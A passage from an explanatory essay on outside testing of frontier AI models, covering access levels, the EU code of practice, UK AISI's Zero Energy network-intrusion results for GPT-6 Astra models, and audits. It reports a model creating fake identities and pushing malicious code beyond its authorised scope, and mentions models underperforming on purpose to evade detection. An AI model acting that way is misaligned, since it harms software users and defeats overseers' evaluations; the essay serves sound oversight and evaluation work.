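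This makes disagreements about access hard to settle. Some critics suspect developers of exaggerating dangers to keep competitors out, and others suspect developers of understating them to protect sales. Either group could be right about a particular model, and an independent test is the most direct way to find out.

Outside testers may also measure something that the developer didn't report. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described tests in which the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, while UK AISI counted how often Astra attacked in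 one set of scenarios. A company deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised would want to know both.

### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can check depends on what the developer provides. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes names for three levels of access, each adding to the one before, so that evaluators, companies and officials can specify what access a result is based on.

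| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch off classifiers | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, how the safeguards work, general statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, see how classifiers respond | How the model connects to tools, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
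| AL3 | Read and alter the model's internal activity, control how fine-tuning adjusts it, examine the classifiers directly | The contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access mainly helps an evaluator interpret a model's failures. If Heron, the invented model from earlier, breaks into a practice network at AL1, the evaluator knows that it can. If Heron fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have chosen poor prompts. AL1 access helps rule out some explanations, because a version without refusal training is much less likely to fail by refusing, and the model's written reasoning may show that it misunderstood the task. An evaluator with AL1 access can report obvious dangers but can't be confident that there are no others.

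At AL2 the evaluator can look for rare answers. Suppose Heron gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but an attacker who keeps asking would eventually get it. If the evaluator knows what the answer looks like, they can use the probabilities to work out how likely Heron is to give it, even if it never appears in testing.

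Permission to fine-tune is probably the more important addition. A model may have learned a lot about a subject but use little of it when asked a question. Training it on a few good examples shows it what kind of answer the evaluator wants, and its score may rise sharply. A few examples could hardly have taught it the whole subject, so it must already have had most of the ability. Heron solved 35 of 100 hacking tasks as delivered and 45 after its developer retrained it. An evaluator who could only ask questions might have reported 35, which would understate what a hosted fine-tuning customer or a thief with the weights could get from the model.

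The evaluator should also report how much training the improvement took. A large dataset can teach a model new skills, and the score then reflects the quality of the evaluator's data as well as what the model already knew.

At AL3, evaluators might be able to detect when a model does badly on purpose, which somebody who sees only its answers could miss. The evidence for these detection methods comes from open-weight models, and no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model when the proposal appeared in January. The developer's own records may be just as useful. An evaluator who read the transcripts behind Heron's original score would see that the testers had given the model little time and few tools.

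The proposal sets the same minimum time for AL1 and AL2, but whatever kind of access evaluators have, the time available limits how much they can do. In a week or two, they mostly run tests they already have. With more time, they can design new tests, fix those that break, and repeat the important ones. A developer in a hurry can partly compensate by giving deeper access, because evaluators can use the model's output probabilities to get a precise estimate from fewer questions. Extra documents help less, since evaluators won't have time to read them.

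### What the EU means by "appropriate"

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests but is much less specific about access and information. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On this reading, AL1 is the minimum a developer can offer, and may be enough for a minor update. AL2 would suit a significantly more capable model, and AL3 a release that depends on the evaluation results.

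The European Commission might read the code differently. The code requires developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards for checks after release. The proposal extends this by inference to checks before release, because the risks and costs are probably similar. The inference seems sensible, but a developer facing a launch date could dispute it.

"Best practice" in the code means what developers generally accept as good practice, so companies could keep the standard low by all giving evaluators little access. The code prevents this for the time evaluators get by specifying a number. AL2 has a different weakness, which is that it combines separate arrangements, some of them from 2022 and 2023, and perhaps no evaluator has ever had all of it at once. The proposal still describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach today.

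### Reading the December report on Astra

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, and AISI didn't plant a way in.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. It had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows computers, and the testers told it only that goal.

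| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Headlines about a five-hour break-in describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all the runs attacked the same network, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different one. There has still been a very large improvement since April, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the weaker network in three of ten attempts.

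AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Four days is far short of 20 business days, but it was long enough to establish that the model could do the task. Extra time matters more when a model fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

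AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. They are most relevant to somebody who steals the weights, finds a reliable way past the safeguards, or has approval to use a version with few restrictions. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards hold, which is what matters for an ordinary account. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can calculate from this the chance that a member of the public could break into Zero Energy, because an attack takes many steps and a user can rephrase a request.

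AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". An outsider has therefore confirmed that the models are dangerous without safeguards. However, the public release depends on those safeguards, and this report contains no independent evidence about them.

Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. The test showed that the models could find a route when nobody interrupted them, but not whether they could hide from a security team, which would have had 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra.

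Real organisations vary widely in how well they would use those hours. In an American exercise, official testers got into two organisations. A water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while a government organisation failed to act on its alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Although the water facility contained the first intrusion, the testers still reached "domain-level compromise", meaning control over a large part of the network, at both organisations (The Hacker News, 2026, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*). Two cases can't show what is typical, but an organisation that ignores its alerts is not much better defended than Zero Energy.

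The models also started with more access than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI's result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker starting from the internet, but better evidence about one who already has access to the internal network, perhaps through a stolen laptop or an employee who opened a malicious file. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

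Some of the smaller conditions made the task easier. AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. It is unclear whether the small network, with no cloud services or real users, made the task easier or harder, because an attacker had fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is true of the models' ability on Zero Energy, but their success rate could be lower against a well-defended company, where people would be trying to stop them.

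Suppose a hospital has automated alarms that nobody watches at night. Its managers can reasonably conclude that an intruder with a foothold in the network and an unrestricted copy of Astra would have a serious chance of taking over much of it for a few hundred dollars. They can't conclude that the intruder would certainly succeed, or that a stranger with an ordinary OpenAI account could do the same. The hospital can reduce the risk by having somebody watch the alarms and by limiting what an intruder can reach from one stolen laptop. The NCSC responded to the advance by writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI changes the risks for all organisations.

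### Voluntary tests and compulsory audits

AISI could run this test before release only because OpenAI gave it the model. Private evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

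Voluntary testing has produced a lot of evidence. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But the developer can choose the evaluator, limit its access and decline to take part next time. An evaluator that needs another invitation has some reason to soften its criticism. A government institute doesn't rely on developers for income but may still rely on them for early access.

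From 2028, Illinois's frontier AI law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the results. A developer could not refuse an audit because it disliked the previous year's findings.

A yearly audit can't replace testing before release, because models change too quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who arrived in December would have been too late to influence any of those releases.

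How much the audits reveal will also depend on whether auditors repeat a developer's tests or only check that it followed its own rules. Heron's developer followed its framework but still put the model in the wrong tier because the first test was too weak. An auditor could find that mistake by repeating the test with better tools, but not by checking only the paperwork.

But an evaluator who sees one model for a few weeks may miss what an auditor would notice, such as staff who routinely ignore alarms, or a released model that differs from the tested one. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI had tested a pre-release version. An auditor with access to the company's records could check what changed.

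Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. Publishing the auditor's level of access would help readers judge the result, because "no serious problems found" is much stronger evidence at AL3 than at AL1.

### Theft, cost and delay

Developers object that evaluators could become a security risk. An evaluator with an unrestricted model has abilities that access tiers keep from almost everyone else, and could use them in an attack or carelessly leak the results. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can reveal details of its design. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

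Hurel and colleagues studied these risks for RUSI. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts. The 39 people who contributed included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts. The researchers found that nobody had mapped the risks well or agreed on standard protections, so developers restrict access as a precaution and evaluators lack the information they need.

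They sort the risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, evasion of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They use a matrix to rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from asking questions to handling training data or using the developer's computers. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. A developer can then match its precautions to the access it gives, instead of guarding against theft of the weights by every evaluator.

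The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often such incidents happen. Google supported the project, and the participants included developers and evaluators, both of whom have a stake in the answer. The study covers only closed models and non-government evaluators, so it doesn't settle what protections a government institute like AISI needs.

Accidents, stolen login details and access that was never revoked can cause harm even when the evaluator is honest. The reported leak of Mythos Preview, which involved a contractor's access, shows this worry is realistic. Companies in other industries already reduce such risks by giving auditors accounts that expire automatically, limiting each person to the information they need, and recording which files they open.

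The risk of weight theft is a stronger objection to AL3 than to AL2, where the evaluator can fine-tune and query the model without holding the weights. At AL3, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators examine the model through a restricted interface or on site. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, can let one party analyse another's data without seeing all of it, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Related privacy tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

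Outside testing also takes up the time of a developer's staff, who have to negotiate terms, set up accounts and answer questions. Standard terms would reduce some of the negotiation, and a single liaison could handle most of the questions. Evaluators also spend time preparing tests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models beat it the first time AISI used it.

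Delay is harder to avoid. A full evaluation of twenty business days, or four weeks, could have taken up more than a third of the roughly 11 weeks between the general release of GPT-6 Astra and the publication of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card. It would also have delayed access for defenders who wanted the new model.

Evaluators can start testing a model while the developer is still training it, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. This shortens the wait before release, but the final version may behave differently. If it scores much higher than the earlier one, the developer should postpone the release until the evaluators understand why.
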